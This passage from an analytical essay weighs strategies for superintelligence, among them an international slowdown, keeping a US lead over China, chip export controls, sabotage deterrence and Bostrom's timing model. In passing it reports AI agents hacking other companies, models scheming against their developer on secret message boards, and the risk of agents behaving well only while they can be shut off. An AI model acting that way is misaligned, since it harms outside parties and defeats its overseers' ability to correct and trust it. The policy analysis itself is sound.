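| Selected auditors see everything and release edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors work in isolation and can send out only a simple signal | 7% | 0% |

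These figures are one author's guesses, but they show the reasoning for accepting the leaks. With full publication, a hidden project could use about five times as much of the progress as under the strictest rule, but the public would learn most of what it needed to judge whether the AIs were safe. The case for publication is stronger if most new algorithms help only projects with enormous numbers of chips, because a hidden project would have few.

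A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that publication cannot be undone. This is a serious weakness in a plan that otherwise tries to keep progress reversible. Researchers in other countries would still know the published algorithms even if the deal failed and governments destroyed the data centres. Sharing the algorithms only with selected auditors at first would preserve the option to publish later, though outside experts would see less in the early years.

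### Who would make the decisions

Alexander acknowledges that in the story America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complains that this makes it hard to tell which events are goals and which are forecasts. The authors point to a supplement that separates the two. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the plan would still help if governments carried it out badly, because much of the benefit comes from monitoring and open research. But *Five counterintuitive insights* warns that a poorly run slowdown could leave the world worse off, for example by using up political support before it had lowered the risk.

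An episode set in 2031 shows how much depends on the people in charge. A Chinese company makes progress towards AIs that keep learning after their release, which would make safety tests done before release ineffective. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

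*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying each other's data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and thought even unstructured bargaining would be better than the present situation. That may be so, but governments might refuse to make their economies vulnerable to a rival before they know how disputes will end.

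In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed, through Forethought, a global convention on the intelligence explosion, at which countries would negotiate how to govern it. A convention could give more countries a say in the rules, but those countries would still need a way to check that everyone followed them.

Even with better procedures, officials could misjudge whether an AI is safe. Before training or releasing a more capable AI, a company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Inspectors can verify how many chips the company used, but not whether officials were right to approve its safety case. Officials might trust the company too readily, or want a reason to proceed. In one version of the story, they approve flawed safety cases. The proposed remedy is openness, which would let independent auditors, rival companies and regulators in other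 countries test the same system. Many reviewers are more likely than one agency to catch a careless mistake, but they offer less protection against an error that most experts share. The threat to destroy data centres would not help, because nobody would have broken the deal.

Governments might also misuse the monitoring. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that inspectors with physical access to AI data centres could read almost everything people did with AI, and that the promised privacy protections are easy to drop. An author replied that the plan would still work if far more AI use were private, and that surveillance would be a greater danger under every alternative except a halt.

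Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the first step. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China as well.

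## The case for keeping a lead over China

Under Plan A, the United States would give up its lead and accept an enforced tie with China. Others who fear losing control of superintelligence want the United States to keep its lead. They argue that a large enough lead would let it slow down shortly before building superintelligence, make its systems safe and still finish first, without having to trust Beijing or search China for hidden data centres.

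### Aschenbrenner's argument

The best-known version of this case comes from the essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher. He expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion that produces superintelligence within about a year, according to one reader's *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Superintelligence would then speed up all of science and technology, including weapons. He thinks the resulting military advantage might be comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. For example, the country with this advantage might be able to find a rival's missile submarines and destroy its ability to strike back.

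In 2024 he thought China could still build superintelligence first, partly because American companies guarded their secrets badly. He feared that the Chinese government could use it to establish a lasting totalitarian regime over the world.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable problem, and that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. A country one week ahead of its rival could not stop to fix a fault without falling behind. With a "healthy lead", it could give up part of that lead to do extra alignment work during the explosion.

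Aschenbrenner doubts that the two countries could agree to slow down while neither was ahead. Governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. In a passage quoted in *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, he writes that "breakout" is too easy. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that only American leadership offers a realistic path to an international regime against the spread of superintelligence. Under his plan, the United States would get ahead first and then negotiate from strength.

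The argument works only if alignment is moderately difficult. If alignment were easy, nobody would need the extra months a lead provides. If it took decades, as some supporters of a halt expect, no plausible lead would be long enough.

### How much time a lead can buy

If a country leads by L months, it can stop for at most L months before its rival draws level. A six-month lead therefore buys at most six months of extra safety work, and usually less. The rival may steal or copy work that would have taken it s months to do. The leader also cannot measure its lead exactly, so a careful government would keep a margin of m months:

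longest safe delay = L − s − m

Suppose the lead is six months. If theft saves the rival two months and the government keeps one in reserve, three are left for slowing down. If spies copy the finished model, none are left. Aschenbrenner therefore wants companies to improve their security before they need to use the lead.

A country could also spend its lead gradually, by moving some of its researchers and chips to safety for the whole race. Suppose superintelligence is T months away at full effort and the country devotes a share f of its effort to safety. If progress is proportional to the remaining effort,

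delay = T · f / (1 − f)

If the leader is twelve months from superintelligence at full effort and six months ahead of its rival, it could devote a third of its effort to safety and finish at the same time as its rival.

Aschenbrenner wants to use the lead late in development because AI systems could then do much of the alignment research. If they made that research ten times as fast, a three-month delay would allow thirty months' worth of research at the old pace. But the lead could shrink by then, because the rival's AI systems would be improving too. If they made the rival's research four times as fast, a rival six months behind at its old pace would need only six weeks to catch up.

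A country's lead over another country is longer than any one of its companies' lead over domestic rivals. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. Even if the United States were a year ahead of China, Anthropic could not use that year to slow down unless the other American companies slowed down too.

### What American policy kept of the argument

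In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, also made American dominance its goal. It called for removing regulations that slow companies down, building data centres faster and enforcing chip export controls more strictly.

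The Action Plan recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government tests of the most capable models for national security risks. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead to be used for slowing development as superintelligence got close, but the plan contained no provision for this.

Later statements moved further from his argument. In September 2026, when Amodei and others were calling for a slower pace, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chair, Brian Mast, defended a bill against chip smuggling as part of "winning the AI Arms Race". Rendall and colleagues conclude that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. That judgement is somewhat harsh, given the research provisions in the Action Plan, but no official has said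 how many months of the lead the United States would be willing to give up, or who would decide.

### Chip export controls

The United States tries to lengthen its lead mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China. Developers train large models on many thousands of chips at once, and American companies design the best ones. If a Chinese company had a quarter as many chips as an American one, a training run that takes the American company three months would take the Chinese company twelve. That would add nine months to the lead, unless the Chinese company found a more efficient method, smuggled chips or rented them abroad.

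The United States introduced controls on chip exports to China in 2022 and loosened them after Trump reached an agreement with Xi Jinping in December 2025. Nvidia could now apply to sell China its H200 chip, which Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* put roughly 18 months behind the company's best. A January 2026 rule had officials review each application instead of refusing by default. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received. Sellers also had to have the chips tested in the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them. Nvidia still could not sell China its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

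Officials then approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, according to House committee records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. More than 30 percent were for companies the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. An H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 described earlier. If all the approved chips were H200s and one developer ran them together at half capacity for 90 days, it could complete about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than two thousand times what DeepSeek used to train V3.

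No Chinese developer received nearly that many. By May 2026 ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but they held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government wants companies to use domestic chips and reportedly worries about hidden vulnerabilities in American ones. The first deliveries came only in August, under Chinese import licences granted case by case, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Beijing's import limits had thus helped restrict Chinese access to advanced American chips, which is also the aim of American export controls.

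On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. A day earlier the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in foreign data centres. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The newspaper also described research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If that is right, the controls have added less to the lead than one would expect from the rules.

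Congress was considering three stricter bills in early December 2026. Congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote use of advanced chips abroad |
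| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Further restricts the chipmaking equipment that companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China |

Anthropic and OpenAI support the bills, according to The Business Times. Opponents argue that the controls strengthen China's chipmakers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bills to the satellite export rules he voted for in 1998, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

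The comparison shows a drawback of the controls, but it does not establish that selling more chips would have kept China dependent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance, and Beijing restricted H200 imports even when Washington allowed them. Still, the controls may add less to the lead each year as Chinese chips improve. That is a reason to use the lead soon, but Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to hold it for the intelligence explosion.

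### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that is behind might sabotage the leader's AI project before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy based on that possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and in the extreme by bombing data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter each state from trying.

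Under Plan A, the two governments would agree to put their data centres within each other's reach, whereas MAIM requires no agreement because the great powers already have hackers, spies and missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors still want the United States to compete in chips and in ordinary uses of AI, and to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. They oppose rushing to build superintelligence because they fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

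The threat of sabotage works only if a government notices a rival's bid for superintelligence in time to stop it. Both sides must roughly agree on what counts as a bid, and the sabotage must set the project back by more than a few weeks. The rival must also believe that the government would attack.

In their reply, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments can see a rival's progress clearly or count on sabotage to stop it. As with Plan A, the warning signs would be unclear, because the decisive step might be a better algorithm running in a data centre that looks the same as before. David Abecassis of MIRI set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. One difficulty is that governments may have only weeks to respond if they wait for clear signs of an intelligence explosion, but may attack a project that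 was never dangerous if they act earlier.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also questioned the strategy. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote a commentary on it, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash studied the risk of preventive attacks in an AI race. Rendall and colleagues, who cite both works, think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take that risk again if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself. The threat of sabotage may therefore fail to prevent a race and still lead to war at the end of it.

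### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also the best reasons to avoid one. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and examine their consequences.

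On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete, hoping to keep the war limited. On this view, the United States could avoid this risk in three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The United States might hide its project, but a project so large would probably be visible through its electricity use, supply chains and staff. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race itself.

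That last possibility is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. China would be confident of winning only if the race were close, and in a close race the United States would have no extra months for safety work. A lead long enough to give the United States time to work on alignment might also be long enough to provoke an attack. Good security creates a similar dilemma because it protects the lead but also removes China's hope of catching up by theft.

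Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that their opponents' assumptions make it more likely. Superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved so fast that other countries had no time to respond, and the same speed would leave researchers little time to learn to control it. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge would also have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and the army, so a race meant to defend democracy from China could end American democracy.

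They call the result a trust dilemma. Each country would prefer that neither build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Yet one of their examples shows how a cautious state could still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, racing halves the chance of the worst outcome. Restraint is better only if an agreement lowers the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

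### The danger of losing, fighting or losing control

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but rely less on their opponents' assumptions. They argue that the United States could lose the race it had started, since at most one country can win, and that it could also provoke a war or lose control of the technology.

Some argue that a race could lead to war even without a deliberate attack on a data centre. Governments might let AI make more military decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can measure AI capability as precisely as they can count planes and missiles, so both sides might believe they would win a war. Taiwan adds to the danger because it is disputed territory and makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

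The argument about loss of control starts from the claim that developers can build a powerful AI system faster if they don't make it safe. Racing therefore favours the least careful developers and draws researchers away from alignment. Secrecy also makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to share safety work.

Critics find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan would turn an American lead into an international agreement. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either frighten the Chinese government into accepting American terms or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. They add that the United States may have partly created the race, though whether it did depends on what China is actually doing.

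### Premises a defender could reject

Defenders of the lead can argue that staying ahead need not look like a bid for dominance. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish general technological superiority, which the United States has long sought, from a rush to build superintelligence. Washington could restrict chip sales and protect its companies' secrets while promising not to build superintelligence without warning. But Beijing would have to believe the promise, and prominent Americans have made that harder. In 2024, for example, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

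A defender of keeping the lead could also reject the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. China would then have less reason to attack, and the United States could still use its lead to do safety work. But if China could not use superintelligence to disarm the United States, Americans could also slow down for longer than their lead, and let China finish first, without risking their survival as a state.

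A defender of keeping a lead could instead argue that Chinese companies might pursue superintelligence for profit while China's leaders dismissed the military consequences as science fiction. The United States would then still need to stay ahead of China, but would have little reason to fear an attack. China's leaders might change their minds during an intelligence explosion, when the evidence would be hardest to dismiss and the United States would be using its lead to pause.

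Widening the lead might even reduce the pressure to neglect safety, because a country a year ahead can take more care than one a month ahead. That answers part of the objection from Rendall and colleagues, although American companies would still be racing each other. Those who favour keeping the lead can also accept one of their proposals, to give China any solution to alignment that Americans find. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would shrink the lead only slightly, provided that the safety methods did not also make Chinese systems more capable.

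The assumption that the US government would use its lead to work on safety is harder to defend. A president who had promised for years to beat China would have to tell American companies to stop while they were winning. In November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. Even with that power, officials would still have to decide that the model posed a greater danger than China did.

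## The case against slowing down

Some people would oppose a slowdown even if China joined and complied. Some think superintelligence is too unlikely or too distant to justify slowing down. Others would accept a large risk because people alive today will die waiting for a safer system. Others fear the power governments would need to enforce the limits.

### Doubts about the danger

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He doubts that it would then keep improving itself until it was hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. He examines an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

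rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

If AI systems do the research, the effort put into improving AI grows with their intelligence. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. If effort and difficulty both grow in proportion to intelligence, AI improves at a steady pace. An intelligence explosion happens only if effort keeps growing faster than difficulty through many rounds of improvement.

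Thorstad expects the difficulty to rise because it has in other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so they had to spend far more on it.

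Bottlenecks could also slow AI down. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would become only ten times faster. Thorstad adds that fast growth often levels off. In a 1960 model, the world's population became infinite by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

He also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather prediction. The chess result is weaker evidence than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

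Advocates of slowing can accept much of Thorstad's argument. A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI research into one, and a system might escape human control without being a thousand times as intelligent as people. His objections count most against scenarios in which superintelligence arrives within days or weeks. Fast progress in 2026 does not refute him, because he accepts that growth can be rapid for a while.

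Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that present methods lead to superintelligence. Large language models (LLMs) learn mainly by predicting the next word. He called them very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence in Paris in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He favours systems that form an internal model of the physical world and predict how it will change. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he is also unworried about humanity's survival.

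In Seoul in October, LeCun argued against a slowdown, according to the Korean report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear. He also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Advocates of slowing would answer that aviation regulators can ground unsafe jets, and that comparable standards do not yet exist for superintelligence.

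LeCun also said that AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. That exception is large because AI research consists mainly of those two fields. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter signed by AI company employees, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating such research. The companies profit from that belief, so it is not independent evidence. But a comment published with the letter describes tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software.

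LeCun thinks developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. But when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, the problem was what they did rather than what they told a user. LLMs may understand the physical world too poorly to become superintelligent, but they could do AI research or attack computers without that understanding. LeCun's preferred methods might also lead to superintelligence one day.

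Sceptics of superintelligence do not have to oppose a slowdown. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI as a whole, because many of the most impressive systems, such as those for studying proteins and driving cars, have little to do with LLMs. He blames the companies' pursuit of superintelligence for harms they could avoid by focusing on useful products.

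The dispute over the size of the danger is mostly about facts, but the two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Thorstad says that predicting an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Supporters of a halt want developers to show that superintelligence is safe before building it. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent could agree with Thorstad about the evidence and still want a slowdown, because a 2 percent chance of everyone dying is high.

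### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom (2026), who did much to make existential risk an academic subject, has produced the most detailed argument against a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares humanity to a heart patient who might die in a risky operation but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

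His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average, because accidents and other causes would still kill some of them each year. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

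(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

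t = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
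| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety work proceeds at a moderate pace. Very fast work soon removes most of the danger, while waiting achieves little if the work is very slow. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people would launch superintelligence when the risk was still about 19 percent. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

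The results change if people value distant years less than near ones. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, discounting future years by 3 percent a year changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, launching immediately is best again. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

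Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. Researchers could use the pause to study the actual system. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

His formula probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because death rates would rise as today's population aged, but the short waits still depend heavily on the simplified death rate.

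Future generations change the answer much more. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, for whom an early death from disease is as final as extinction. For humanity as a whole, ordinary deaths do not end the future, because other people are born. The main danger of waiting is then the yearly chance, h, that something other than AI destroys humanity first. If safety work reduces the risk from AI at rate r, the chance of survival is highest if people launch when that risk has fallen to

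h / (h + r)

Suppose that h is 0.1 percent and safety work again cuts the risk from AI by 10 percent a year. People should then wait until the risk falls to about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that would take about 29 years.

That calculation doesn't always favour a long delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish actors should accept even more risk. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best if future generations count, as he argued in 2003.

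In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for publishing the calculation for existing people first, because policymakers might act on it. He also thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life. Many care about their grandchildren, or about humanity continuing, and Bostrom's calculations mostly leave out such preferences. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

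The argument raises questions of value, such as whether future people count and whether a few people may risk everyone's lives, and questions of fact, such as how fast safety work reduces the risk and whether superintelligence would end ageing. Medical progress could make a slowdown less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that treatments would soon slow age-related decline by 90 percent, a fifty-year wait would do less harm than a ten-year wait does now. Specialised medical AI, which MIRI's draft treaty would allow, might help develop such treatments, but nobody knows whether it could do so without superintelligence.

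### The power to enforce limits

Others object to a slowdown because of who would control superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made this case on 10 August 2026 in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things. He therefore wants to give superintelligence to as many people as possible, so that they can check one another and limit the power of companies and governments.

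Zuckerberg gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. By the same reasoning, he argues that many competing AI agents, each serving a different person or business, would keep any one of them from taking over. He considers it most dangerous for companies to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. This is a strong objection to a slowdown that only delays public releases, but a much weaker one to a limit on training, which would also restrict the models companies have internally.

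Members of the Trump administration suspect that companies ask for regulation to benefit themselves. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, the government should ask whether they would benefit the public or the incumbent. In October, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The administration has also opposed international control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

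This suspicion has some basis. A company that already has a powerful model can keep selling it while a training limit stops newcomers from building a better one, and a large company can more easily afford inspections and safety reports. But a halt would also stop the leading companies from building their next models. Zuckerberg has his own commercial interest, since Meta plans to supply AI agents to billions of people. Incumbents' interests also can't explain why campaigners who want to stop those companies support a halt.

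Governments could misuse the power to enforce a slowdown. Bostrom warns that a national moratorium that exempts the armed forces could move AI development into secret military projects and make a coup easier. A global ban could avoid that exemption, but strict enforcement might eventually lead to worldwide totalitarian rule, while lax enforcement would leave the work to covert projects and uncooperative states. A temporary ban might also become permanent, because officials could always find a reason to extend it. For these reasons, he finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause voluntarily until a rival catches up.

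Zuckerberg's critics accept that concentrated power is dangerous but think he neglects loss of control. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI's models had already schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that his essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models hacked another company.

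If an AI system does not reliably serve its owner, handing out millions of copies will not create a balance of power among people. Zuckerberg replies that billions of people would use personal agents only if they trusted them, so widespread use would show that developers had solved alignment. But widespread use would not show this, because an agent might behave well only while people could still switch it off.

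Zuckerberg describes how the balance might fail. A self-improving system might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could become more powerful than all the others combined. To prevent this, he wants companies to devote most of their computing power to ordinary people's goals. He also hopes several companies will reach self-improvement at about the same time. If a system showed signs of harmful behaviour, he wants companies to "coordinate and adjust", which could include slowing down, though he gives no details.

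Critics of Zuckerberg's plan can also reject both giving everyone superintelligence and leaving it to a few. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in AJC's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open source approach on AI* (2026), wants governments to arrange a pause on advanced AI and encourage controllable tools that help people without replacing them. Companies could still publish the weights of less capable models, but critics of centralised power would consider it a serious loss that companies could not publish models above the pause's limit.

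A slowdown could concentrate power, but its advocates can reduce that danger by limiting what inspectors may see and dividing authority among several bodies. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would leave home computers unmonitored. Racing could also concentrate power.

A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe. If enforcing a slowdown lowered the risk of extinction from 15 to 10 percent but carried a 3 percent chance of producing such a dictatorship, it would reduce total existential risk. If that chance were 7 percent, enforcement would increase the total. These chances are matters of fact, though nobody can measure them, but the choice also depends on how bad one considers dictatorship compared with extinction. Someone who considers it only half as bad would accept enforcement in both cases.

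## Whether more time lowers the risk

The case for enforcing a slowdown assumes that people would be safer if superintelligence arrived later. One reason is that alignment research could catch up. Developers can make systems more capable without knowing how to control them, so the danger depends on how far safety work lags behind capability. Delay helps if it slows capability more than safety work, but a law that stopped both would leave the gap unchanged.

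Institutions also need time to respond. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the experts gave at least even odds that technology would develop over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the current pace, technology would change as much in the two years a legislature might take to pass a law as it now does in twenty.

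A gradual rise in capability also lets people notice failures while they can still correct them. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026, but people stopped them and studied what had happened. If each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, people will probably survive its failures. This benefit requires development to continue slowly. During a complete halt, researchers would have longer to work on the failures they knew about but would see few new kinds.

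### Risks of a transition and risks that accumulate

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated the risk of taking a dangerous step from the risk of remaining in a dangerous state. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses this distinction to ask when superintelligence should arrive. Creating it is a step risk, or transition risk, because humanity faces most of the danger once, whenever it happens. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are state risks, because there is some chance of them every year. An aligned superintelligence could protect people from such disasters. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make the transition safer, but also leaves humanity exposed to state risks for another year.

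McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built immediately would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add about 0.0001 percentage points of existential risk a year, but dangers that people create, such as engineered viruses, probably add far more. A long delay might also mean facing another dangerous technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, without a superintelligence to help. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander expects the falling risk from AI and the rising risk from everything else to become equal after decades rather than centuries.

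### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 20 percent risk if it arrived today, that every five years of safety work halves this risk, and that other catastrophes add 0.1 percent a year. These numbers are only an illustration. If a is the risk at arrival, h the yearly risk from everything else and t the number of years people wait, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^t · (1 − a)

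After ten years, safety work has halved the risk at arrival twice, from 20 to 5 percent. The chance of getting through ten years of other dangers is 0.999^10, or about 0.99004. The total is

1 − 0.99004 × 0.95 ≈ 5.9%

If safety work achieves nothing, the risk at arrival is still 20 percent and the total is

1 − 0.99004 × 0.80 ≈ 20.8%

Delay would then have raised the total risk slightly. But to offset the other dangers, safety work would only have to lower the risk at arrival from 20 to 19.2 percent over the decade. Even if those dangers were ten times as large, a delay with effective safety work would lower the total risk to about 14 percent. The calculation leaves out people who would die of ordinary causes during the delay.

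A rival could matter much more. Let q be the chance that a careless rival builds superintelligence first, with a total risk of 30 percent. The risk with a ten-year delay is then

(1 − q) · 5.946% + q · 30%

This equals the original 20 percent when

q = (20 − 5.946) ÷ (30 − 5.946) ≈ 58%

Delay lowers the risk if q is below 58 percent. But if safety work achieves nothing, delay raises the risk whatever the rival does.

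On these assumptions, short delays lower the risk only slightly. Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain six months. That would lower the risk only from 20 percent to about 18.7 percent, even if no rival used the time to get ahead.

### Evidence on the pace of safety work

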